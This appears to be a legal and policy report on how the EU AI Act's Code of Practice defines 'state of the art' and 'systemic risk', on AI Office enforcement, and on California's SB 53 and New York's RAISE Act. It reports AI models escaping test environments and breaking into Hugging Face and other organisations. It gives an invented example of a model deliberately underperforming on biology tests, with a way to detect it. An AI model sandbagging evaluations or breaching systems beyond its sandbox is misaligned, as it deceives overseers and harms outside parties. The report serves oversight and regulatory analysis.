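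A hypothetical developer releases a flagship model in March after a full assessment, then a smaller, cheaper version in June. The smaller model is weaker in general. It scores 41% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, compared with the flagship's 58%, but 75% on a hacking test, compared with the flagship's 60%. For biological risk, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation that the chapter normally requires before release, and it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. Neither exemption applies to the risk of cyberattacks.

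This works somewhat like relying on a precedent, where a lawyer also has to show that the new case doesn't differ from the old one in any way that matters. But the developer itself, rather than a judge, decides that the reference model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office must have received the report but doesn't have to approve it. Models from before July 2025 don't even need an assessment under the Code to serve as references. Each developer will mostly use its own models as references, because competitors rarely share enough information about theirs.

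The mechanism helps settle how much testing the smaller versions need. It does little for the most advanced models, since a new flagship usually scores higher than the last one, so the harder question of how much testing a flagship needs remains open.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if an incident gives reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference for the second model or complete everything it had skipped. The appendix doesn't require it to withdraw the second model in the meantime, although the developer's other commitments might. Courts don't usually give people who relied on an overruled precedent a similar period to adjust.

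### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office announced the Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). That week, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) described it as support for companies preparing for enforcement, then six months away. The European Commission publishes the taskforce's members and rules of procedure in a document called the Vademecum.

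The fourth meeting took place on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office presented ways for providers to analyse how people use a model after release. This can reveal risks that pre-release tests missed. The AI Office also said that providers should use "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover proceeding because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe, only in exceptional circumstances. The rest of the meeting dealt mainly with copyright, including what providers must tell rights holders about the programs that collect training data from the web.

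The item on usage analysis shows how such meetings add meaning. Measure 3.5 of the Code lists eleven examples of how to monitor a released model, from collecting user feedback to paying people who find flaws, but signatories need only take the list into account. The AI Office chose usage analysis for its presentation, which gave them a strong hint about what it expects to see.

According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office published its report of the meeting on 3 August. The article overstates the meeting's force when it describes it as having real teeth, since nobody can fine a company for ignoring a presentation. It is more convincing when it argues that these meetings show which readings of the Code prevail in practice, long before any case leads to a fine. Providers outside the Taskforce can also learn the AI Office's view from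 the published report.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests on 26 August.

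Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models, without naming them. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
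- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Separately, questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Euractiv's version is more likely to be right about the safety questions, because it comes from an interview with the commissioner and because the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter had expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have the heavier duties.

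Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have used the period before enforcement to check whether their models fall under the duties, draft their documents, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code or find another way to comply with its three chapters. If Mätzler is right about the Code, the AI Office would be using the Code's contents to judge even the "alternative adequate means" that the Act allows. This is the reading of one lawyer who advises companies on compliance, so it is only modest evidence of what the AI Office thinks.

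The questions show which subjects the AI Office cares about, but not what answers it would accept. For example, a developer can tell from a question about evaluators' access that access matters, but not how much is enough. The subjects were consistent with what the AI Office had been doing. It had discussed outside evaluators with experts on 15 July and monitoring after release with signatories on 17 July.

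Some providers received no safety questions. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. Those private conversations may include the most specific account so far of what the AI Office considers enough, but competitors that weren't part of them can't follow it and the public can't criticise it.

If a company doesn't answer, Euractiv reports, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate a model itself or demand specific measures. As a last resort, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules. Arab48 reports that in October Virkkunen also mentioned guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. Specific guidance on time would help the developer with five weeks before its launch more than anything in the August questions. Also in October,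 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about recent incidents.

### Putting numbers and names to "adequate"

The AI Office has made the most public progress on the requirements for outside evaluators. The safety chapter requires them to be "adequately qualified" and independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on both points. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records that experts from 19 organisations attended. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office answered their questions and concerns at the workshop and in a report published on 21 October.

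This comes closer than the August requests to the kind of official endorsement that could give a practice authority. The AI Office made a proposal, heard from people outside the companies it regulates and published its replies. One weakness is that it chose participants partly for their experience of evaluating models, so some were probably helping to design a system that will score them. The Commission also describes the report as the AI Office's "current views", which may change as the field develops. A developer that hires an evaluator with a good score therefore has strong evidence of good faith, but no guarantee that the same score will be enough next year.

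A week later the Commission published a study of Commitment 8, the part of the chapter about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing its risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the process, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The measure includes a detailed model answer, and a company that follows it counts as compliant. Under this model, for example, the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development.

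Even this example of how to comply applies only "as appropriate" for the model's risks. That may be why the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on Measure 8.1 as the part most in need of clarification. It interprets the text as a court would, by its ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose, and considers general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It then notes how the measures reflect best practices in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities and a checklist.

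The study uses "best practice" in a wider sense than the glossary, where only the views of AI providers count. That seems sensible for a question of company organisation, where other dangerous industries have far more experience. The study isn't binding, but it gives compliance staff a checklist from the Commission's digital department, and a company that departs from it will probably want to record why.

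### Who decides where the forefront is?

None of these documents establishes who decides whether a testing method is state of the art. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) propose an answer in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, and The Future Society, a policy organisation. It appeared in April 2026, after a workshop on an early version in October 2025.

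The memo's main argument starts from the glossary, where best practice depends on what providers accept. If the state of the art also depended on their acceptance, the two terms would mean the same thing. Eder and colleagues therefore conclude that the wider expert community, including academics, civil society and independent specialists, decides what counts as state of the art. Anyone, including providers, can advance the forefront, but they need evidence that others can check, such as peer review or an independent reproduction of the result.

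This is a better reading than one that lets providers decide what counts as the forefront, because a handful of companies could then lower the legal standard by agreeing to ignore an inconvenient test. But the glossary doesn't mention experts, so the memo fills a gap the drafters left.

Eder and colleagues propose three criteria, which they base on precedents in EU law:

- **Availability.** Providers must be technically able to adopt the measure now. Its inventor may disclose only part of it if full disclosure would be dangerous or make it less effective.
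- **Proportionality.** The measure must offer the best available balance between effectiveness and burden. If two tests each find 70% of a model's dangerous abilities, and one takes ten days and the other fifteen, the slower one fails. A twenty-day test that finds 85% could still pass, especially where the risk is high or uncertain.
- **Verifiability.** People other than the provider must be able to check the claims made for the measure.

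Availability and verifiability can conflict. A test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons may contain information that nobody should publish, so few outsiders can check whether the test works. Part of the memo's answer is a three-step process. First, somebody monitors for gaps in existing methods. Companies, academics and others then develop measures to fill them and send their evidence to the AI Office. Finally, the AI Office judges whether a measure meets the criteria, with help from the Act's Scientific Panel where necessary, and announces the result.

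Eder and colleagues present the state of the art as something experts establish, but in their process an official makes the final decision. This is probably unavoidable, because experts disagree, some of them work for developers, and a company about to release a model needs one answer.

To make the process work, The Future Society recommends that the AI Office issue guidance on how to judge effectiveness, open secure channels for submitting evidence, give the Scientific Panel a formal role and regularly consult existing expert networks. It also recommends that the Office keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. The register would reach people whom the Signatory Taskforce doesn't, including researchers trying to improve on the listed methods.

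Whether the AI Office can do all this depends on its staff. In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who had led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development. They recommended a technical foresight unit, a safety unit of 100 people and a review of the chapter about every two years, with guidance in between. A year later, the office had some of the expertise it needed. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting. By 23 November 2026, the panel was still defining the scope of its first work on evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second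 regular meeting*.

### How one laboratory's test could become a duty

An invented example shows how these parts could work together. A laboratory suspects that its new model is deliberately underperforming on biology questions. On an ordinary test, the model answers 35% of the questions correctly. The laboratory then trains it briefly on similar questions, rewarding correct answers, and the score rises to 60%. That gain is too large to come from so little training alone, so the model probably had much of the knowledge already.

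In January the laboratory uses the method before a release. It describes the test in its report to the AI Office and records why it chose the method. No other developer knows about the method, so nobody could reasonably expect them to use it.

In April the laboratory publishes instructions. By June two university groups have reproduced the effect on other models and found that the method adds three days to a normal testing period of 20 business days. The method now has a strong claim to be state of the art under the memo's criteria, because providers can adopt it, outsiders have checked it, and three days is a short delay for uncovering nearly twice as much knowledge in a model as earlier tests had found.

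The AI Office then has to decide whether to say that the method is state of the art. Under the memo's proposal, it would consult the Scientific Panel and enter the method in the register. Without a register, it could present the method at a Taskforce meeting or publish guidance. Guidance would carry more weight with signatories because they have agreed to read the chapter in line with it.

Other developers might have to act before that. They must update a model's report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined their case for its safety, and the Code gives a major improvement in evaluation methods as an example. A rival with a model already on the market might therefore have to test it again "within a reasonable amount of time". If the laboratory's older models turn out to have more knowledge than it thought, they could also lose their status as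 safe references, which would start the six-month period for any model that relied on them.

If the rival refuses to use the method, the AI Office can ask for the reasons the rival recorded under Measure 10.1. Having always used the ordinary test would be a poor reason. The rival would have a good reason if it could demonstrate that its own method finds the same hidden knowledge in one day, because recital (f) treats an equally effective and more efficient method as an advance. The rival's method might then replace the laboratory's test at the forefront.

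A year later, every provider uses some version of the test and considers it the best available, so it has become best practice. If researchers have found something better in the meantime, the test is no longer state of the art.

The test may have become compulsory when the laboratory published it, when the universities reproduced it or when the AI Office endorsed it, and the difference would matter a great deal to a developer that released a model in May. A dated entry in a register would remove most of the doubt. But developers would be tempted to treat the register as a complete list and stop looking for anything better, so the AI Office would have to keep it up to date.

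### What following the Code is worth

The Code has more influence in practice than its limited legal effect suggests. The European Commission has said that it will focus enforcement on monitoring signatories' adherence to the Code, so an official who examines a signatory's tests will start with the Code's definition of "state of the art". The Commission expects providers that have not signed to face more paperwork and less legal certainty.

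The Commission and the board found the Code adequate, but following it does not guarantee compliance, as Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes. The Court of Justice could read "state of the art" in Article 55 differently from the Code's glossary. It might decide that the best method in common use is enough, or that the law requires something stricter than the AI Office has accepted.

Falling short of the voluntary Code does not in itself breach the Act. But a signatory that skips a measure loses its easiest evidence of compliance and has to persuade the Commission that what it did instead was good enough.

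## What counts as "systemic risk", and who has decided so far?

The duties in Article 55 apply only to providers of models "with systemic risk", and systemic risks are also what those providers must look for. A numerical threshold in the Act has largely settled which companies are covered, and the Code has largely settled which dangers count. In summer 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied to those tests.

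### Three conditions

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, sets three conditions that a risk must meet to count as systemic. A hypothetical model that is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software illustrates them.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If free models from two years ago can find the same security flaws as the most advanced models, the risk isn't specific to the frontier. Oddly, once every cheap model can break into hospital networks, the danger is greater because more people can cause it, but on a literal reading it is no longer systemic.

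The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model with fifty users could therefore qualify if it helped them hack hospitals. The definition doesn't quantify "significant", but under an annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

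Finally, the harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for instance through products that other companies build on the model. The wording leaves unclear whether the risk, its impact or the negative effects must be able to spread. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's safety chapter specifies the impact. A model that dozens of software companies have built into their products easily meets this condition, but one that only its developer uses may not.

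### A number in place of a judgment

Applying these conditions to every new model would be slow, so *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act provides a shortcut. A model falls under the heavier duties if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nobody has to show a significant impact on the market or a way for harm to spread, so a model can be classified as one "with systemic risk" before anyone has identified a systemic risk that it poses.

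Developers can estimate the figure in advance using a common approximation, which is six times the number of parameters (the values adjusted in training) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model trains on. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, and raising the parameter count to 120 billion brings it just over, to 1.08 × 10²⁵.

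A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, the Commission's guidelines require the provider to base this argument on the model's capabilities. For example, a company that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train an inefficient model could submit test results far below those of the leading models. The company has the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject the argument.

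The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, with reasons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. A small model that works well as an agent could therefore come under Article 55 even if it took little compute to train.

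### Five providers or hundreds of models?

The drafters of the safety chapter had expected about 5 to 15 providers to have the heavier duties, but they thought the threshold would soon cover too many models. In July 2025 they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Those models could come from fewer companies, since one provider can release many. But a company well behind the frontier would have to do the same work as the leaders, even though its models would by definition pose few risks specific to the frontier.

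The 10²⁵-operation threshold becomes outdated quickly because computing power gets cheaper. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaches it in about twelve days. The drafters suggested raising the threshold, giving providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, or using measures other than computing power. They also suggested that the Commission announce it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

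Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without reopening the whole Act. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposed regular reviews that October.

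*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 and put work on the criteria for systemic risk further down. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to changing it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026.

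The Commission had put the 10²⁵ threshold on its own list for review, so this delay shouldn't be read as a considered judgment that the number is right. Its enforcement suggests a narrower view of which developers to focus on. In August 2026 it sent safety questions to developers of the "most advanced" models, which is close to what the drafters had recommended. But a provider above the threshold that received no questions still has the duties, and the Commission could ask about them at any time.

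### Four dangers and an open list

The Code does much more than the Act to pin down which dangers a provider must assess. Its safety chapter names four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must treat as systemic:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
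- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

This is narrower than what the legislature had in mind. Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act also mentions major accidents, economic security and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The drafters addressed the difference by adding an open list, which requires signatories to consider further risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The chapter's examples range from public mental health to the concentration of power. Signatories then check each candidate risk against the three conditions in the Act's definition and against features such as how fast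 the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it.

A developer whose chatbot might worsen depression in some users has to consider the risk, because public mental health is one of the examples. But it might decide that older chatbots do the same harm, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. It could drop the risk from its assessment on those grounds, though it could not do the same for biological weapons.

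The two groups of risks also differ in how signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, they must use measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, they may use different criteria if capability levels don't suit the risk. The open list therefore leaves much of the decision to the company, at least until the AI Office challenges its reasoning.

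The Commission seems to read the list more broadly. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, which it published when enforcement began in August 2026, lists the four risks and adds threats to fundamental rights. A signatory that has never found a systemic risk to fundamental rights would be wise to record why.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both companies had informed the Commission before going public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was about to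 gain its enforcement powers and was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

None of the Code's four risks fits these events neatly. Its description of cyber offence is mainly about malicious people using a model, and nobody had asked these models to attack outsiders. Loss of control is closer, but a developer could argue that it never lost the ability to shut its model down.

The Commission has since used one of these labels in public. It convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss what it calls "incidents of loss of control of models". According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Commissioner Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. The name of a meeting has no legal force, but a developer would now struggle to claim surprise if the AI Office treated an escape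 from a test environment as a loss of control.

Press accounts differ on when the Commission sent its formal questions about the incidents. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter an investigation. Citing the Euronews report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) said that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient.

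In November, however, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, 6 November (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). There were probably at least two rounds of questions, and some of the October coverage may have confused them with the more general requests of August. In the latest round, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe.

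In early December, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January 2027. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, which was as far as the investigation had gone by 5 December 2026.

Formal proceedings would do more to clarify the law. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, lets a company see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings. The Commission would have to explain how it reads the AI Act, and companies would have a reason to say where they disagree, since fines could reach 3% of turnover.

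### Does the Act cover a model nobody has released?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 separately exempts research, testing and development before that point. Lawyers quoted in the October coverage concluded that the Act doesn't cover what happens in a test.

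A Commission official gave a different answer, which Punto Informatico reproduced in October. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This is sensible policy, because people outside the laboratory need protection from an escaped model whether or not it is for sale, but it is hard to find in the text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A model that breaks into a company's servers may well affect the market, but nobody has supplied it to anyone. Article 2 does deny the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which doesn't fit an accidental escape well.

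The Commission has a better argument that doesn't depend on the escape. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting at its large pre-training run, and signatories must have their safety framework in place at least two weeks before release. So once a developer releases a model, the AI Office could ask whether the developer managed the risks properly beforehand, including the risk that a test would go wrong. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

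This argument also has a gap, because a developer doesn't become a model's provider until it releases the model. A company could keep its most dangerous model in-house and argue that Article 55 doesn't apply. The official's reading would close that gap, at least after the model had caused damage outside the company.

The dispute might also be narrower than it looks, because developers often test models that are already on the market, and the research exclusion doesn't help them there. The Commission's question about which models were involved is especially important because the AI Office doesn't need a new legal theory to ask how a provider controlled a model that was already on sale in the EU.

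One official's remark to the press is weak evidence of a settled reading, and the formal requests are somewhat stronger evidence. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, so the AI Office has had to tell OpenAI and Anthropic which provisions it is relying on. Their replies don't show that they agree, since companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information and can still argue later that the Act never applied.

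### When does a model have a "serious incident"?

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. But the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, and a model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover an incident or malfunction of a model on its own.

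That reading would make the duty nearly useless, and it fits the summer's events poorly. An agent that browses the web and runs programs needs software around the model, and in the European Commission's view, an AI agent will typically count as an AI system. The tests therefore probably involved AI systems, even if no customer ever used them.

It is less clear whether a break-in causes a harm that the definition covers. The definition requires a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that uses a stolen password to read some files may cause none of these.

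The Code fills the gap for signatories with a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Signatories must report these within five days of learning that their model was involved, compared with two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. However, where the Code uses a term that the Act defines, the Act's definition applies. A signatory could therefore report a breach without accepting that the Act required it.

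The deadlines also depend on when the developer learns of the incident. If an agent breaks into a server on 1 June and the developer finds out on 20 June, the report is due by 25 June. If the developer never finds out, no deadline applies. This is a practical problem. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The Code does require signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports.

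Virkkunen also said that the companies always have to report incidents and that the Commission had received such reports. She evidently thinks the duty covers break-ins during tests. The companies' reports are poor evidence that they share her view, partly because signatories have agreed that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Official guidance may not settle the matter soon, because the planned guidance on serious incidents listed in a Council of the EU document is for providers of high-risk AI systems, who have a separate reporting duty.

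### The same phrase in platform law

The EU had already used "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms. The largest platforms have had duties under that law since August 2023, three years before the AI Office could enforce Article 55. The law doesn't define "systemic risk" but lists four kinds: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children and people's well-being.

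The duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. This threshold has held up better than the 10²⁵ compute threshold because it measures reach directly and faster chips don't affect it. Amazon challenged it, arguing that online marketplaces don't pose systemic risks. In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected the challenge without having to decide how much risk Amazon's marketplace creates. It held that the legislature could reasonably treat platforms of that size as a possible source of systemic risks.

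Platforms must assess their risks every year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the results. Outsiders therefore see much more than they do under the AI Act. But each platform largely chooses its own method, so one company's "medium" risk may be another's "high". It is also easier for an auditor to check whether a platform carried out its assessment than whether its measures were enough.

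The Commission's cases have mostly clarified how to carry out an assessment. In July 2025 it reached a preliminary finding against the online marketplace Temu, partly because Temu had relied on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. Other platforms could infer that they need to use their own data. The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned transparency and deceptive design. By the end of that year, the Commission had not issued a final decision finding that a platform had breached its systemic risk duties.

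The European Commission closed its case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, by agreement. It had opened proceedings in April 2024 because TikTok launched the app without first assessing the risks, including addiction. That August, TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made the promise binding. The case took 105 days and gave other platforms a strong reason to assess new features before launch, but it left open how addictive an app must be to pose a systemic risk.

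The AI Act also lets the Commission accept binding commitments from a provider and close the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic could commit to isolating their test environments better, and the Commission could accept those commitments without deciding whether the Act covered the tests.

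## How do American laws turn developers' own rules into the standard?

Senate Bill 53, California's main law on advanced AI, has been in force since January 2026. It requires each large developer to write its own safety rules, publish them and obey them. The state can penalise a developer for breaking the rules it wrote, but the law has no equivalent of "state of the art".

### A duty to obey one's own document

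Under California's SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a "frontier AI framework", the state's name for a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

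The first subject a developer must describe under SB 53 is how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't make those practices binding, so a developer that described adopting very few of them would arguably comply. SB 53 also doesn't name anyone to decide when the industry has reached a consensus, whereas the EU's AI Office can issue guidance on how to read the Code.

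The hurried developer in the earlier example tested its model for one week, while its seven competitors tested for four. SB 53 doesn't require it to match them. But if it promised four weeks in its own framework, it broke the law, even if one week was enough to find every danger. If it promised "appropriate" testing, the attorney general would have to argue about what "appropriate" means, much as the AI Office would in Europe.

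SB 53 covers models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The framework duty applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Frameworks must address "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

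The attorney general's office enforces SB 53, according to a summary by the Governor of California (2025). The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company under the framework duty. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption.

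The legislature recorded in the act that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", and it turned this voluntary practice directly into law. But it required only that each company have a framework, and left most of the content to the company.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters tried to reduce opposition by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also gave up the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on this.

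### New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, imposed a more traditional duty. It required "reasonable" safety protocols and safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. ARI, an advocacy group, preferred this version in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) because it would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect them.

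Governor Gavin Newsom of California described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced most of its original duties with ones modeled on California's.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
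| Developers with the framework duty | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who sues | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general |

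New York's new office will oversee these developers on a continuing basis, while California gave its reports to an agency that mainly handles disasters. A shared reading of the frameworks could therefore be more likely to develop in New York. But New York's law had not yet taken effect in early December 2026, so every dispute so far has come from California or from general laws.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

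The first public accusation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with "high" cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore needed the safeguards before releasing the model and did not appear to have them.

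OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

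A court would first have to decide how to read an ambiguous framework. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would support the Midas Project's reading. They also tend to interpret an unclear penal law in favour of the accused, which would support OpenAI's reading. A framework resembles both, since a company writes it and the state punishes breaches of it.

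If the safety report materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, but if it only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing more to do. A company that can "clarify" its framework in each model's release documents can adjust its promises to suit each model.

The Midas Project seems right that OpenAI should have fixed the wording before the release, because OpenAI controlled the text and could easily have rewritten a paragraph. That doesn't prove OpenAI broke the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By 5 December 2026 the office had announced no action over the model, and no court had ruled on the accusation.

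### After the Hugging Face break-in

Another limit is SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. California's position was that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not meet it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

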